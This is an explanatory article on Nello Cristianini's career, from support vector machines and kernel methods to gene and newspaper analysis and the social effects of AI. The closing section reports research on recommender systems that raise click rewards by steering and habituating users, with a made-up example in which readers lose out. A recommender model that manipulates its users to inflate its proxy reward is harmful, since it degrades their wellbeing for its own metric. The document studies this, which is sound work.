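# Nello Cristianini: a career from kernel methods to the social effects of AI

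## Education and kernel methods, 1968 to 2004

Nello Cristianini, born in Gorizia in north-eastern Italy in 1968, is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Bath. He became known around 2000 for textbooks and papers on support vector machines, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into two classes. He later applied machine learning (building programs that find patterns in examples and use them to predict new cases) to genes and news, then studied AI's effects on people and institutions. Few researchers have worked on both the mathematics of learning and the social effects of AI.

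### From Trieste to Bristol

Cristianini got his first computer, a Sinclair ZX80, in 1981, he told Anthony (2024) in *Meet the Academic*. He attended a high school that specialised in classics and took his first degree, in physics, at the University of Trieste before formally studying machine learning. Before the web, he ordered articles and books through the university library, which also helped his English. His degree thesis, begun in 1995, was on PAC learning, a theory of how many examples a learner needs. He told Correale (2017), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale è un’opportunità*, that he prepared it with Marco Somalvico, an AI pioneer at the Politecnico di Milano, because he wanted to know how a machine becomes intelligent.

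He then moved to Britain. A University of Bristol profile lists a master's degree in computational intelligence from Royal Holloway, University of London; a doctorate from Bristol; and a research assistantship back at Royal Holloway. The author notes to his first textbook, on another University of Bristol page, also mention a period of study at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He received his doctorate in 2000. Colin Campbell supervised his thesis, *Large Margin Strategies for Machine Learning*, according to his entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project. By the end of 2001 Cristianini was working for a company in California.

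### How many examples are enough

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Leslie Valiant introduced the model in 1984. A hypothesis, in this theory, is a candidate rule for labelling items, and a learner picks one from a set H. Suppose that H is finite and that the learner always finds a hypothesis with no mistakes on its m training examples. Then it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

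Here |H| is the number of hypotheses in the set and ln is the natural logarithm. The "approximately" in the name refers to ε, the highest acceptable error rate on new items. The "probably" refers to δ, the accepted risk that an unlucky sample leads the learner to a hypothesis with an error rate above ε.

Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove the bound in a few lines in *COS 511*. A bad hypothesis, one with an error rate above ε, gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

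With a million hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln |H| is 13.82 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Their sum is 18.42, and dividing by 0.05 gives 368.4, so 369 examples are enough. This checks out because 0.95 to the power 369 is about six in a billion, so the chance that even one of a million bad hypotheses fits all the examples is about 0.006, below the permitted 0.01. A thousand times as many hypotheses would raise the requirement only to 507 examples, because it depends on the logarithm of |H|. Halving ε instead would raise it to 737.

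The guarantee requires that the examples be drawn independently from the same source as the future cases, and that H contain a hypothesis that fits every example. If no hypothesis does, the University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives a different bound, (1/(2ε²))(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)), which requires 3,823 examples in the same case. The guarantee is then that every hypothesis in H has an error rate on the sample within 0.05 of its true error rate.

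A bigger problem is that most useful sets of hypotheses are infinite, such as the set of straight lines in a plane, which makes ln|H| useless. The solution is to count the different ways the hypotheses can label a given sample. For example, if each hypothesis is a cut-off point on a line and labels everything to its right positive, the infinitely many cut-offs can label four points in only five of the sixteen possible ways. The standard measure based on this count is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For flat boundaries it equals the number of dimensions plus one, so a learner needs more examples when it takes more numbers to describe each item. The guarantee is useless when there are more dimensions than examples, as in the spaces where support vector machines work.

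### The widest gap

A linear classifier takes an item x, described by a list of numbers, and computes w·x + b. Here w is a list with one weight for each entry of x, the inner product w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. The classifier puts the item in class +1 if the total is positive and in class −1 if it is negative. The boundary between the classes is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. If one hyperplane separates the two classes of training examples, infinitely many others do too. The support vector machine (SVM) chooses the one with the widest gap between it and the nearest examples.

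Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so one can fix the scale by having the nearest examples on the two sides score exactly +1 and −1. The margin, meaning the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, is then 1/||w||, where ||w|| is the length of w. The whole gap is 2/||w||. (Some authors use "margin" for the whole gap.) A wide gap therefore means a short w, and training becomes the following problem:

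minimise ||w||²/2, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ. With just two examples on a line, a negative one at 1 and a positive one at 5, the solution is w = 1/2 and b = −3/2. The boundary sits at 3 and the gap is 2/(1/2) = 4, as it should be. The problem is convex, so it has no false optimum in which the training could get stuck, and this was a real attraction at a time when neural networks needed many tricks to avoid one.

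To solve it, one attaches a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint, which leads to w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Only the examples on the edge of the gap, called support vectors, can have a multiplier above zero. Removing all the other examples would not move the boundary. With w in this form, the training problem and the finished classifier use the examples only through inner products.

That last fact is what lets kernels in. Many classes have no straight boundary between them in the original description but do have one after a mapping φ into a feature space with more coordinates. A kernel is a function K(x, z) that returns the inner product φ(x)·φ(z) without computing φ. The tutorial by Cristianini (2002), in *Support Vector and Kernel Methods for Pattern Recognition*, uses K(x, z) = (x·z)² for items with two coordinates. For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the inner product is 3 + 2 = 5 and the kernel gives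 25. The matching map is φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂), which sends the two items to (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2). Their inner product is 9 + 4 + 12, again 25. Here the saving is trivial. But Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, point out that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 on 200 inputs may call for a feature space of a billion dimensions, while the kernel still needs only one inner product of 200 terms and a power. The decision rule becomes

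f(x) = sign(Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b)

Cristianini did not invent any of this. Vapnik's work on the widest-gap hyperplane goes back to 1965. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik combined it with kernels at AT&T Bell Laboratories and tested the combination on images of handwritten digits in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (1992). Cortes and Vapnik then added the "soft margin", which lets some examples fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty. All of this work was in print by the year Cristianini began the Trieste thesis.

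### The partnership with Shawe-Taylor

John Shawe-Taylor, a professor at Royal Holloway, had worked on discrete mathematics before learning theory. He coordinated a European collaboration of sixteen universities on neural and computational learning. Much of his early work with Cristianini was about why a flat boundary in a billion dimensions should predict anything.

The answer depends on the margin. If all the data fit in a ball of radius R and the classifier separates them with margin γ, then the error rate on new items is of the order of (R/γ)²/m, leaving out constants and logarithms, whatever the number of dimensions. This version is fragile, though, because γ depends only on the example nearest the boundary. In *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution*, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998) derived bounds from the margins of all the examples. The form that Cristianini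 later taught replaces R² with R² + Σξᵢ², where ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the target margin.

In a made-up case, R = 1 and 10,000 examples all lie at least 0.2 from the boundary, except for one stray at 0.01. The older expression must use γ = 0.01 and comes to 1, which guarantees nothing. The newer one keeps γ = 0.2, adds 0.19² for the stray, and comes to about 0.0026. The newer bound gave the soft margin a justification it had lacked, and the pair developed it further in *On the Generalisation of Soft Margin Algorithms* (2002). Bounds of this type are usually too loose to predict an actual error rate, but they helped explain why a wide margin works and showed designers what to optimise.

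Practical difficulties as well as theoretical ones held SVMs back. In *Simple Learning Algorithms for Training Support Vector Machines*, Campbell and Cristianini observed that the method worked well on real data but had "failed to establish" itself as a common tool, partly because the standard implementation needed specialist optimisation software. They offered short iterative procedures that reach the same solution. SVMs were also hard to learn, because newcomers had to gather the subject from learning theory, optimisation and functional analysis, which had different habits and notation. Cristianini and Shawe-Taylor's 2000 textbook, *An Introduction to Support Vector Machines*, brought this material together in one volume for students and practitioners, and probably did more for Cristianini's reputation than any single theorem.

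The two also helped to organise the new field by editing a journal issue on kernels with Robert Williamson of the Australian National University. Their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Kernel Methods* (2001) reports that they chose ten papers from about 28 submissions.

### Kernels for text

An SVM needs only the kernel values, so the items it classifies do not have to be lists of numbers. Lodhi, Saunders, Shawe-Taylor, Cristianini and colleagues (2002) applied this to documents in *Text Classification using String Kernels*. Their kernel treats a text as a string of characters and compares two texts by the subsequences of k characters that they share, whether or not the characters are adjacent. A subsequence that stretches over l characters of the text gets the weight λ^l, with λ between 0 and 1, so gaps reduce its weight.

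With k = 2, the word "cat" contains c-a and a-t, each with weight λ², and c-t with weight λ³. "Car" contains c-a, a-r and c-r. The two words share only c-a, so the kernel is λ²·λ² = λ⁴. Each word's kernel with itself is 2λ⁴ + λ⁶, and dividing by this value corrects for length and gives 1/(2 + λ²), or 0.44 for λ = 0.5. "Car" and "bat" share no pair, so their kernel is zero. Listing every subsequence of a real document would be impractical, but a recursive calculation gives the same result in time proportional to k times the product of the two documents' lengths.

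The main experiments used 470 Reuters news stories, 380 for training and 90 for testing, and the results are averages over ten runs. The table below gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds; a perfect score is 1. The word kernel compares documents by the words they contain, and the n-gram kernel compares them by runs of five adjacent characters. For the string kernel, also at length five, the table shows the best result among the values of λ tested.

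| Category | Word kernel | n-gram kernel | String kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| Acquisitions | 0.802 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Crude oil | 0.904 | 0.937 | 0.948 |
| Corn | 0.762 | 0.847 | 0.845 |

The string kernel outperforms the word kernel in all four categories, even though it uses no information about where words begin and end. It scores almost the same as n-grams, and its scores are slightly inflated because the best λ was picked after the results were known. So allowing gaps, which was the new idea, seems to have mattered less than the move from words to characters. Subsequence length mattered a good deal. With λ at 0.5, the score for crude oil fell from 0.936 at length five to 0.764 at length ten. The corn scores are based on only ten positive test documents per run and vary widely between runs.

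### Kernel-target alignment

Results like these raise a practical question, which is how to tell a good kernel from a bad one before training anything. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed a measure in 2001. For m examples, a kernel yields an m × m table K of its values on every pair. The alignment of two such tables is

A(K₁, K₂) = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / √(⟨K₁, K₁⟩⟨K₂, K₂⟩)

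where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ means: multiply matching entries and add everything up. "Alignment" here means similarity between two matrices, and has nothing to do with making AI systems follow human intentions. It is the cosine of the angle between the tables when one reads each as a long list of numbers, so identical tables score 1.

One can judge a single kernel by comparing it with an ideal table that has +1 where two examples belong to the same class and −1 where they do not. A kernel that treats each example as similar only to itself has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its alignment with the ideal table is 1/√m for m examples, or 0.1 for a hundred, and approaches zero as the sample grows. The low score is right because such a kernel captures no structure in the data.

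The paper proves that the alignment on a sample is unlikely to be far from its expected value, because replacing one example changes the sums behind it only slightly. A high score should therefore carry over to new data. The paper also uses the measure to improve a kernel. It breaks the table for labelled and unlabelled examples into its component patterns (its eigenvectors) and gives more weight to those that match the known labels. On a breast cancer data set with half of the labels known, this raised alignment on the held-out half from 0.084 to 0.181. With only 20 per cent known, alignment rose from 0.072 to 0.273 on the labelled part but fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the rest, because the method had fitted accidents in a small sample. The gain in the accuracy of an SVM was very slight even with more labels, and results on a second data set were less conclusive.

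Alignment, as defined in 2001, could also give a high score to a kernel that carries no information. If a kernel returns 1 for every pair of examples, and 90 per cent of the examples are positive, its alignment with the ideal table is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. Centring the kernels, which means subtracting the average position of the examples in feature space, reduces this kernel to zero. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) used a centred measure and reported methods that consistently beat an equal-weight combination of kernels, which earlier methods had struggled to do. The paper starts from the 2001 definition but calls the resemblance superficial.

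### The second textbook and the rise of deep learning

*Kernel Methods for Pattern Analysis*, the second book with Shawe-Taylor, followed in 2004. It moved the emphasis from one classifier to a toolkit in which any suitable algorithm works with any kernel. This is possible because the algorithms can run on kernel values alone. Grouping similar items, for example, needs only the distances between them, and the squared distance between two items in feature space is K(x, x) − 2K(x, z) + K(z, z), which for the worked example above is 25 − 50 + 100 = 75. Fitting curves and spotting anomalies also need only kernel values. Together, the two books have more than 20,000 citations.

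Papernotes' *SVM*, an unsigned summary, estimates that SVMs led in handwriting recognition, text classification and bioinformatics for about 15 years after 1995. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable units, then took over in images, speech and language. For many researchers the turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, which a deep network won by a wide margin. Two features of kernel methods help to explain the change. First, the table of pairwise values grows with the square of the number of examples, so a million examples require a trillion entries. Approximations exist, but they lose some of the method's elegance. Second, somebody has to choose the kernel, and Cristianini had warned in his own tutorial, under the heading "No Free Kernel", that a good choice takes prior knowledge of the target. A deep network learns its features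 from the data instead, but it lacks the convex training problem and much of the theory of kernel methods. In 2024 Cristianini told Anthony that both new ideas and computing power had changed AI, and he named large language models as the major recent development.

Kernels are still used, but for a narrower range of problems than before. They suit problems with hundreds or thousands of examples, which are too few for a deep network to learn from well. They are also central to Gaussian-process regression, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and so helps researchers decide which costly experiment to run next.

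## Gene data, newspapers and social media in California and Bristol, 2000 to 2019

Cristianini began working on biological data before finishing his doctorate. In 1999, while visiting the University of California, Santa Cruz, he joined computer scientists and biologists who were using SVMs to predict what genes do. After several years in California, he returned to Bristol and switched from studying genes to studying newspapers and social media.

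### Posts and honours

In *Support Vector and Kernel Methods for Bioinformatics* (2002), Cristianini listed himself as a senior scientist at BIOwulf Genomics. By January 2004 he was in the statistics department of the University of California, Davis. He was an associate professor there, according to The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics. He may have started at a lower rank, since the speaker notes of the Data Science Summer School (2019) mention only "faculty positions", in the plural. The notes also list undated visiting positions at the University of California, Berkeley, and his post as Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Bristol from March 2006.

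In 2006 Cristianini received a Royal Society Wolfson Merit Award. The Wolfson Foundation and the British government's Office of Science and Technology jointly funded these awards, which went to about 25 scientists a year, according to the University of Bristol's *Wolfson Award for Professor Cristianini*. Thomson Reuters included him in its 2014 list of highly cited researchers, which it compiled by counting papers in the top 1 per cent by citations for their field and year. Papers that introduce a widely used method tend to do well by this measure.

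### Predicting what genes do

A DNA microarray is a glass slide with thousands of spots of DNA, one for each gene. Researchers use two dyes to label genetic material from two batches of cells, one normal and one exposed to a condition such as heat shock, and wash it over the slide. The ratio of the two dyes at a spot shows whether the condition made that gene more or less active.

In *Support Vector Machine Classification of Microarray Gene Expression Data*, Brown, Grundy and colleagues (1999) described each of 2,467 yeast genes by a list of 79 such ratios, one from each experiment. Earlier researchers had grouped genes with similar lists, then looked at what the genes in each group had in common. Brown and colleagues instead trained SVMs on genes whose function was already recorded in a public database, and tested whether the SVMs could pick out other genes with the same function. They chose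 five classes that biologists expected to show up in gene activity. They also included a sixth class as a control that no method should be able to learn, because its proteins share a shape but have no reason to be active together.

The classes were very small. Only 17 of the 2,467 genes belonged to the tricarboxylic-acid (TCA) pathway, which helps cells produce energy. With so few positive examples, an SVM that tolerates some errors can do best in training by misclassifying all of them. To prevent this, the group added a constant to each gene's kernel value with itself, with a larger constant for the larger class. This let the many negative examples lie close to the boundary and kept the few positive ones away from it.

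The table shows results for three of the classes. The score is the number of false positives plus twice the number of missed genes, so lower is better. The radial kernel measures similarity by the distance between two genes' lists. The last row gives the score for putting no genes in the class, which follows from the class sizes.

| Method | TCA pathway (17 genes) | Respiration (30 genes) | Ribosome (121 genes) |
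|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with radial kernel | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| Parzen windows | 28 | 42 | 22 |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | 29 | 30 | 25 |
| C4.5 decision tree | 41 | 52 | 73 |
| MOC1 decision tree | 35 | 64 | 78 |
| No gene in the class | 34 | 60 | 242 |

The radial SVM had the best score in all five learnable classes. If it and Fisher's discriminant were equally good, it would win all five comparisons by chance one time in 32, so this is only decent evidence that it is better. The decision trees were at a disadvantage because they ran on default settings with no allowance for small classes, and on the TCA pathway both did worse than a program that rejects every gene. Even the SVM found only 9 of the 17 TCA genes, with 8 false positives. It found 117 of the 121 ribosomal genes, with 9 false positives.

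In the published version, *Knowledge-based analysis of microarray gene expression data by using support vector machines* (2000), Brown, Grundy and colleagues also predicted roles for uncharacterised yeast genes. *Systematic Learning of Gene Functional Classes From DNA Array Expression Data* later compared SVMs with small neural networks on the same kind of task. By the scoring rule above, the networks came close on ribosomal genes (17.4 against 16.2 for the SVMs) but were well behind on the TCA pathway (31 against 23.6).

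### Merging several kinds of evidence

Gene activity is only one clue to what a protein does. Biologists also had protein sequences, which are strings of letters, and records of which proteins interact, which form a network. Lanckriet, De Bie and colleagues (2004), in *A statistical framework for genomic data fusion*, computed a table of kernel values from each kind of data. Cristianini was one of the five authors. They added the tables together with weights:

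K = μ₁K₁ + μ₂K₂ + … + μₘKₘ, with every μᵢ ≥ 0

Adding two kernels has the same effect as putting their lists of features side by side, and the weights set how much each list counts. The method chooses the weights together with the SVM boundary. Multiplying a kernel by ten would widen the gap between the classes without adding any information, so the method fixes the sum of the combined kernel matrix's diagonal entries. The optimization problem remains convex, as in ordinary SVM training.

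The group tried this on two tasks in yeast, recognising the 138 ribosomal proteins among 1,125 whose complexes were known and the 497 membrane proteins among 2,318 whose location in the cell was known. They repeated each test 30 times, training on a random 80 per cent of the proteins and testing on the rest.

Merging the data helped identify membrane proteins. At a cut-off that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the other proteins, the best single kernel found 17 per cent of the membrane proteins and all seven kernels together found 36 per cent. Accuracy rose from 81.3 to 88.7 per cent. The 81.3 per cent figure is weaker than it sounds, because calling every protein a non-membrane protein would be right about 78.6 per cent of the time.

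It is less clear how much the learned weights contributed. The next table gives the percentage of true members found at the same 1 per cent cut-off. The group made the random kernels from random numbers, so they carry no information. The ribosomal rows leave out gene activity, which alone found 98 per cent of these proteins.

| Kernels combined | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosomal: 5 real | 88.2 | 75.2 |
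| Ribosomal: 5 real, 6 random | 88.2 | 59.7 |
| Ribosomal: 5 real, 12 random | 88.1 | 42.9 |
| Membrane: 4 real | 35.7 | 33.9 |
| Membrane: 4 real, 4 random | 34.1 | 26.2 |

With gene activity included and no random kernels, equal weights did as well as learned ones on ribosomal proteins. Learning the weights therefore mostly protects against useless data, which helps when nobody knows in advance which data are useless. *More Is Better*, a review of ways to merge biological data, calls the framework pioneering and reports that it outperforms equal weights, but it did so in only some of these tests.

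The group also ran the ribosomal classifier on about 5,000 proteins that the database had not assigned to any complex, and it classified 14 as ribosomal. Nine of these came from doubtful genes that lie directly opposite real ribosomal genes on the DNA, so the microarrays had almost certainly measured the activity of the real genes instead.

Cristianini also wrote a textbook with Matthew Hahn, *Introduction to Computational Genomics*, which Cambridge University Press published shortly before he received the Wolfson award.

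### ThinkBIG

At Bristol, Cristianini turned to media content analysis, using computers to measure the content of millions of news and social media texts. The work was related to his earlier research on gene data. Some researchers had proposed studying culture through large bodies of text, with an approach that drew as much on genomics as on the humanities, and his group took up the idea. By 2013 he had worked with Ilias Flaounas, Justin Lewis and others on an automated study of topics, style and gender in the news.

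The European Research Council (ERC) then gave him an Advanced Grant of €2,112,798 for ThinkBIG, a project on patterns in big data that ran from 2014 to 2019. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the group had three aims: to develop algorithms for very large data sets; to find new uses for them, particularly in the social sciences; and to study the ethical and epistemological problems that arise when societies, businesses and scientists come to rely on data, along with legal, cultural and technical tools to reduce the risks.

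The project brought engineers together with social scientists and humanities scholars, according to the ERC's *Ethics and AI* (2021). Cristianini also worked with philosophers, lawyers and neuroscientists. Thomas Lansdall-Welfare and Saatviga Sudhahar did much of the computing for the newspaper study, with James Thompson, a Bristol historian, and Lewis, a media scholar at Cardiff.

### 150 years of British newspapers

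An earlier study of five million digitised books had tracked cultural change by counting words. Critics objected that it ignored meaning and context, left out periodicals and might have used a biased sample. In *Content analysis of 150 years of British periodicals*, Lansdall-Welfare, Sudhahar and colleagues (2017) tried to address these objections by analysing 35.9 million articles (28.6 billion words) from 120 regional and local papers published between 1800 and 1950. They picked titles from twelve regions for long unbroken runs, legible scans and a balance of political opinion. They estimate that the sample covers 14 per cent of the regional papers of the period, but the figure is rough because they divided 120 by the average number of titles in directories from only three years.

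To detect events, the team counted how often a word or short phrase appeared each year and divided by the total number of words printed that year. Terms for wars, coronations, epidemics and conclaves (the meetings that elect popes) peak sharply in the right years, while the same events are much harder to date from the books. This was a test of the method, since the team already knew the dates and chose words with few other meanings.

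In the same counts, mentions of electricity overtook those of steam in 1898, and mentions of trains overtook those of horses only in 1902, some sixty years after the railway age began. "British" became more common than "English" at the end of the nineteenth century. William Gladstone received more coverage than his rival Benjamin Disraeli even while Disraeli was prime minister. Mentions of Victorian values declined overall, as other scholars had suggested, but mentions of "thrift" and "patience" did not. "Panic" peaked in 1826, 1847, 1857 and 1866, all years of banking crises, even though the sample was chosen to limit the weight of London.

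Counting words can also mislead. Mentions of "the economy" rose in 1922 and 1932, but when the team read the articles, the phrase seemed to refer to the need to save money. The few early mentions of "train" were mostly about processions or the training of animals. Letting researchers choose the words adds another risk, because among tens of thousands of possible words, some will match any historical story by chance. The team reused word lists from earlier studies where they could, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

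To study more than single words, the researchers used software that recognises names and links them to Wikipedia entries. It found about 264 million mentions of a million different people, places and organisations. To identify gender, they used titles, first names and pronouns rather than Wikipedia, which has its own gender imbalance. They counted 25.9 million references to men and 10.2 million to women, so 28 per cent were to women. That share rose slowly after 1900. Modern papers mention about three men for every woman, so there seems to have been little progress since, although these are different kinds of newspaper.

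The scanned text is the weakest part of the data. The software that converted page images into text estimated its own word accuracy at 77 per cent on average, so nearly one word in four may be wrong. That estimate was not a count of errors against the original pages. The team's main defence was to compare words affected by the same noise. If the software misses 23 per cent of all words, 100 mentions of trains and 80 of horses become 77 and about 62, and trains still lead. But this works only if both words are equally hard to read, and a small difference could shift the date when one overtakes the other by some years. The name-recognition software was 97 per cent accurate on modern web news, but its accuracy on old newspapers is also uncertain because the team had no hand-checked sample of them to test it on.

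The method also does not explain the changes it finds. Lansdall-Welfare said in the University of Bristol's *What did Big Data find when it analysed 150 years* that understanding what the findings mean for people will always belong to the humanities and social sciences. Lewis likewise told Cardiff University that the approach would never replace qualitative analysis. The method is most useful for suggesting where a historian should look. A related study, *Discovering Periodic Patterns in Historical News*, depended less on which words researchers chose, because it searched for regular cycles in the 25,000 most common words of both British and American papers.

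### Gorizia and Twitter

A smaller newspaper project took Cristianini back to his birthplace, Gorizia. *Can We Trust AI?* (2021), a page on the ThinkBIG website, lists it as "Big data, Algorithms, and the Princely County of Gorizia and Gradisca", after the Habsburg territory whose capital was Gorizia until the First World War. In *ThinkBIG Patterns in Big Data*, a set of slides from ThinkBIG's last months, Cristianini labels the Italian newspapers "full stack" and describes going "from a box of microfilms to a map". Both phrases suggest that the group handled every stage itself.

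The group also studied how the language of social media changes over the day. For *Diurnal variations of psychometric indicators in Twitter content* (2018), Dzogang, Lightman and Cristianini collected 800 million tweets from the 54 largest British cities between 2010 and 2014, excluding 2012. They used 73 word lists that psychologists had developed to measure emotions, concerns and styles of thinking. All 73 indicators had a 24-hour rhythm, and in 65 of them it was the strongest cycle.

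Two patterns account for 85 per cent of the differences between the 73 average daily curves. One peaks between 6 and 10 in the morning, when people write more about work and achievement and in a more analytical style. The other peaks between 3 and 5 in the morning, when people write more about death and religion and express fewer positive emotions. The 85 per cent figure applies to averages over several years and does not measure how predictable any one person is.

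The group anonymised the tweets as they collected them, so they could not tell whether the same people change overnight or different people are awake at 4 a.m. The morning pattern resembles the daily rise and fall of the hormone cortisol, but Dzogang and colleagues call any causal role for the hormone "pure conjecture". A later study, *Diurnal patterns in Twitter sentiment in Italy and United Kingdom are correlated*, still leaves open whether such cycles come from the body clock or from outside events.

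### Gender bias in word embeddings

The newspaper study had found far more men than women in the news, and language software learns from such text. Much of this software used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words near it. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) examined GloVe, a standard set of embeddings with 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words, learned from Wikipedia and newswire text.

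They scaled every word's vector to length one, so that the inner product of two vectors measures how similar the words are. To measure how male a word is, they took its inner product with the average vector of a list of male words, and they did the same for female words. Science and mathematics were closer to the male words, and the arts were closer to the female ones. Across 62 occupations, the association with gender correlated at 0.57 with the share of men in those jobs in Britain (another passage of the paper gives 53 per cent). So the embedding partly reflects real employment, but it also reflects its sources. "Secretary" is among the most male occupations, perhaps because newswires often write about secretaries of state.

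The result also depended on the choice of names. With a short list from earlier research, male names were closer to words about work and female names were closer to words about family. Most of this difference disappeared when the group used a much larger list of baby names.

To remove the bias, they used a projection that other researchers had published in 2016. The difference between the lists for "himself" and "herself" gives a gender direction b, scaled to length one. Each word w then becomes

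w − (w·b)b

which removes the part of w that lies along b, and the result is scaled back to length one. After this step the gap between male and female names in their association with work and family shrank by 37.5 per cent for the short list and 66 per cent for the long one. The correlation between occupations' gender associations and real employment fell to 0.178, which is not statistically significant. Sutton and colleagues warned that a general solution is probably impossible, and that many biases have no convenient pair of opposite words to define a direction.

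Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, made a more basic objection. They tested two methods of removing gender bias and found that each reduced the bias by its own measure, but that the bias could still be recovered from the distances between supposedly neutral words. A made-up embedding with three numbers per word, the first being the gender direction, shows how this can happen. In it, "nurse" is (−0.48, 0.60, 0.64) and "engineer" is (0.48, −0.60, 0.64). Projecting out the gender direction sets the first number of both words to zero. But if other stereotypically female jobs also have a positive second number, they still cluster around "nurse", and a simple classifier can still separate them from the stereotypically male ones.

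Cristianini nevertheless became more confident that bias could be removed. The 2019 slides read "We can probably remove it", while in 2021 he told the ERC that his group had shown it could be done. He suggested that software for screening job applicants could ignore any information indirectly related to race, gender or religion. Gonen and Goldberg found that this kind of indirect information remained after debiasing, so the 2018 results support a narrower claim, that a projection reduces particular measured associations.

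The objection still stands in 2026, though fixed embeddings are no longer the main concern. Large language models compute a new list of numbers for a word each time it appears, based on the sentence around it. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) tested two early models of this kind, ELMo and BERT, by checking whether they produced stereotyped conclusions from neutral sentences. Removing a gender direction from the full representations did not reduce the bias, but it did help to remove it only from the first layer, where each word or word fragment still has a fixed list.

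## Research on how AI affects people and society, 2016 to 2021

By 2016, Cristianini's group had spent years measuring the content of newspapers and social media. The software that chooses what people read online also collects data about them. ThinkBIG's third aim was to study the ethical problems of relying on data, and as part of this work Cristianini began to examine how learning systems affect the people who use them.

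### The turn to social effects

Cristianini wrote two articles for *New Scientist* in 2016, "Intelligence reinvented" and "A different way of thinking", and later cited both when he described how AI researchers had moved from logical rules to learning from data. In 2017 he gave the annual lecture of STOA, the European Parliament's panel on science and technology. The lecture took place in Brussels on 21 November, according to DW Innovation's *Meet Us @ the STOA Annual Lecture* (2017).

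In *How should we manage media in the age of artificial intelligence?*, Boucher, Kritikos and Lawrie (2017) report Cristianini's view that training AI systems on "data in the wild", which people had produced for other purposes, had led to several forms of discrimination. He also said that people could not function outside the system, yet it could monitor them. He saw promise in the GDPR, the European data protection law due to take effect in 2018, but only if it led to new ideas and technologies rather than more box-ticking like that brought by cookie notices. The University of Bristol's *STOA Lecture 2017* includes his line "We have created a new medium, one that looks back at us". He served on STOA's advisory board from 2020 to 2024.

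Cristianini's main co-authors in these years were Christopher Burr, a postdoctoral researcher at Bristol who later moved to the Alan Turing Institute; James Ladyman, a philosopher at Bristol; and Teresa Scantamburlo, who worked with Cristianini at Bristol before moving to Ca' Foscari University in Venice.

### Steering the user

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, start from the standard model of a decision-maker. An agent in state s picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

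EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) U(a, s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of each state, and U measures how good that state is for the agent. For a recommender system, the action is what to show and the environment is the user. A common stand-in for U is the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click. The system's reward then depends on what the user does, so the system may be able to increase its reward by changing the user's behaviour.

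In a made-up example, a news site has one free slot and two stories, a report on the local hospital and a piece of gossip. People click on the report 10 per cent of the time and on the gossip 16 per cent. Each person who reads the report gains 4 points of benefit, while each person who reads the gossip loses 1 point because they regret the lost time. The system, which starts with none of this information, shows each story 1,000 times, records about 100 clicks on the report and 160 on the gossip, and from then on shows only the gossip. Over the next 10,000 visits it collects about 1,600 clicks instead of 1,000, but its users lose about 1,600 points instead of gaining 4,000. The system cannot detect this loss from the click data, because a click does not show why someone clicked.

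Now suppose that a month of gossip forms a habit, so that people click on gossip 20 per cent of the time and on reports 8 per cent. The gap between the two has doubled, and the system has changed its users in a way that raises its own reward. Burr and colleagues call such lasting changes second-order effects, and they expect them to arise by accident. A system that optimises clicks over many visits could also learn to produce them as a strategy, giving up some clicks today so that users click more later.

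The model also distinguishes several kinds of influence. Coercion removes options, as when a user cannot skip an advertisement. Deception misleads the user about what an option is worth, as clickbait does. Trading offers something that benefits both sides. Nudging doesn't change the options or their payoffs but exploits mental habits, such as the tendency to accept default options. A nudge can also benefit the user, as when a fitness tracker suggests a walk at a good moment.

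The 2018 paper uses the earlier news research as evidence. In 2012 Elena Hensinger, working with Cristianini, had trained a program on pairs of stories from the same outlet and day, one popular and one not, using only headlines and short descriptions. When the program ranked 33 outlets by their appeal to the BBC's audience, it placed the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* above the BBC itself. Burr and colleagues suggest that such systems learn what people cannot resist, which may differ from what they want. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The program learned which of two headlines readers would click on a page they had already chosen to visit. The click data leave out their decision to visit the BBC and not the *Sun*, which is also a preference.

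### Reading traits from online traces

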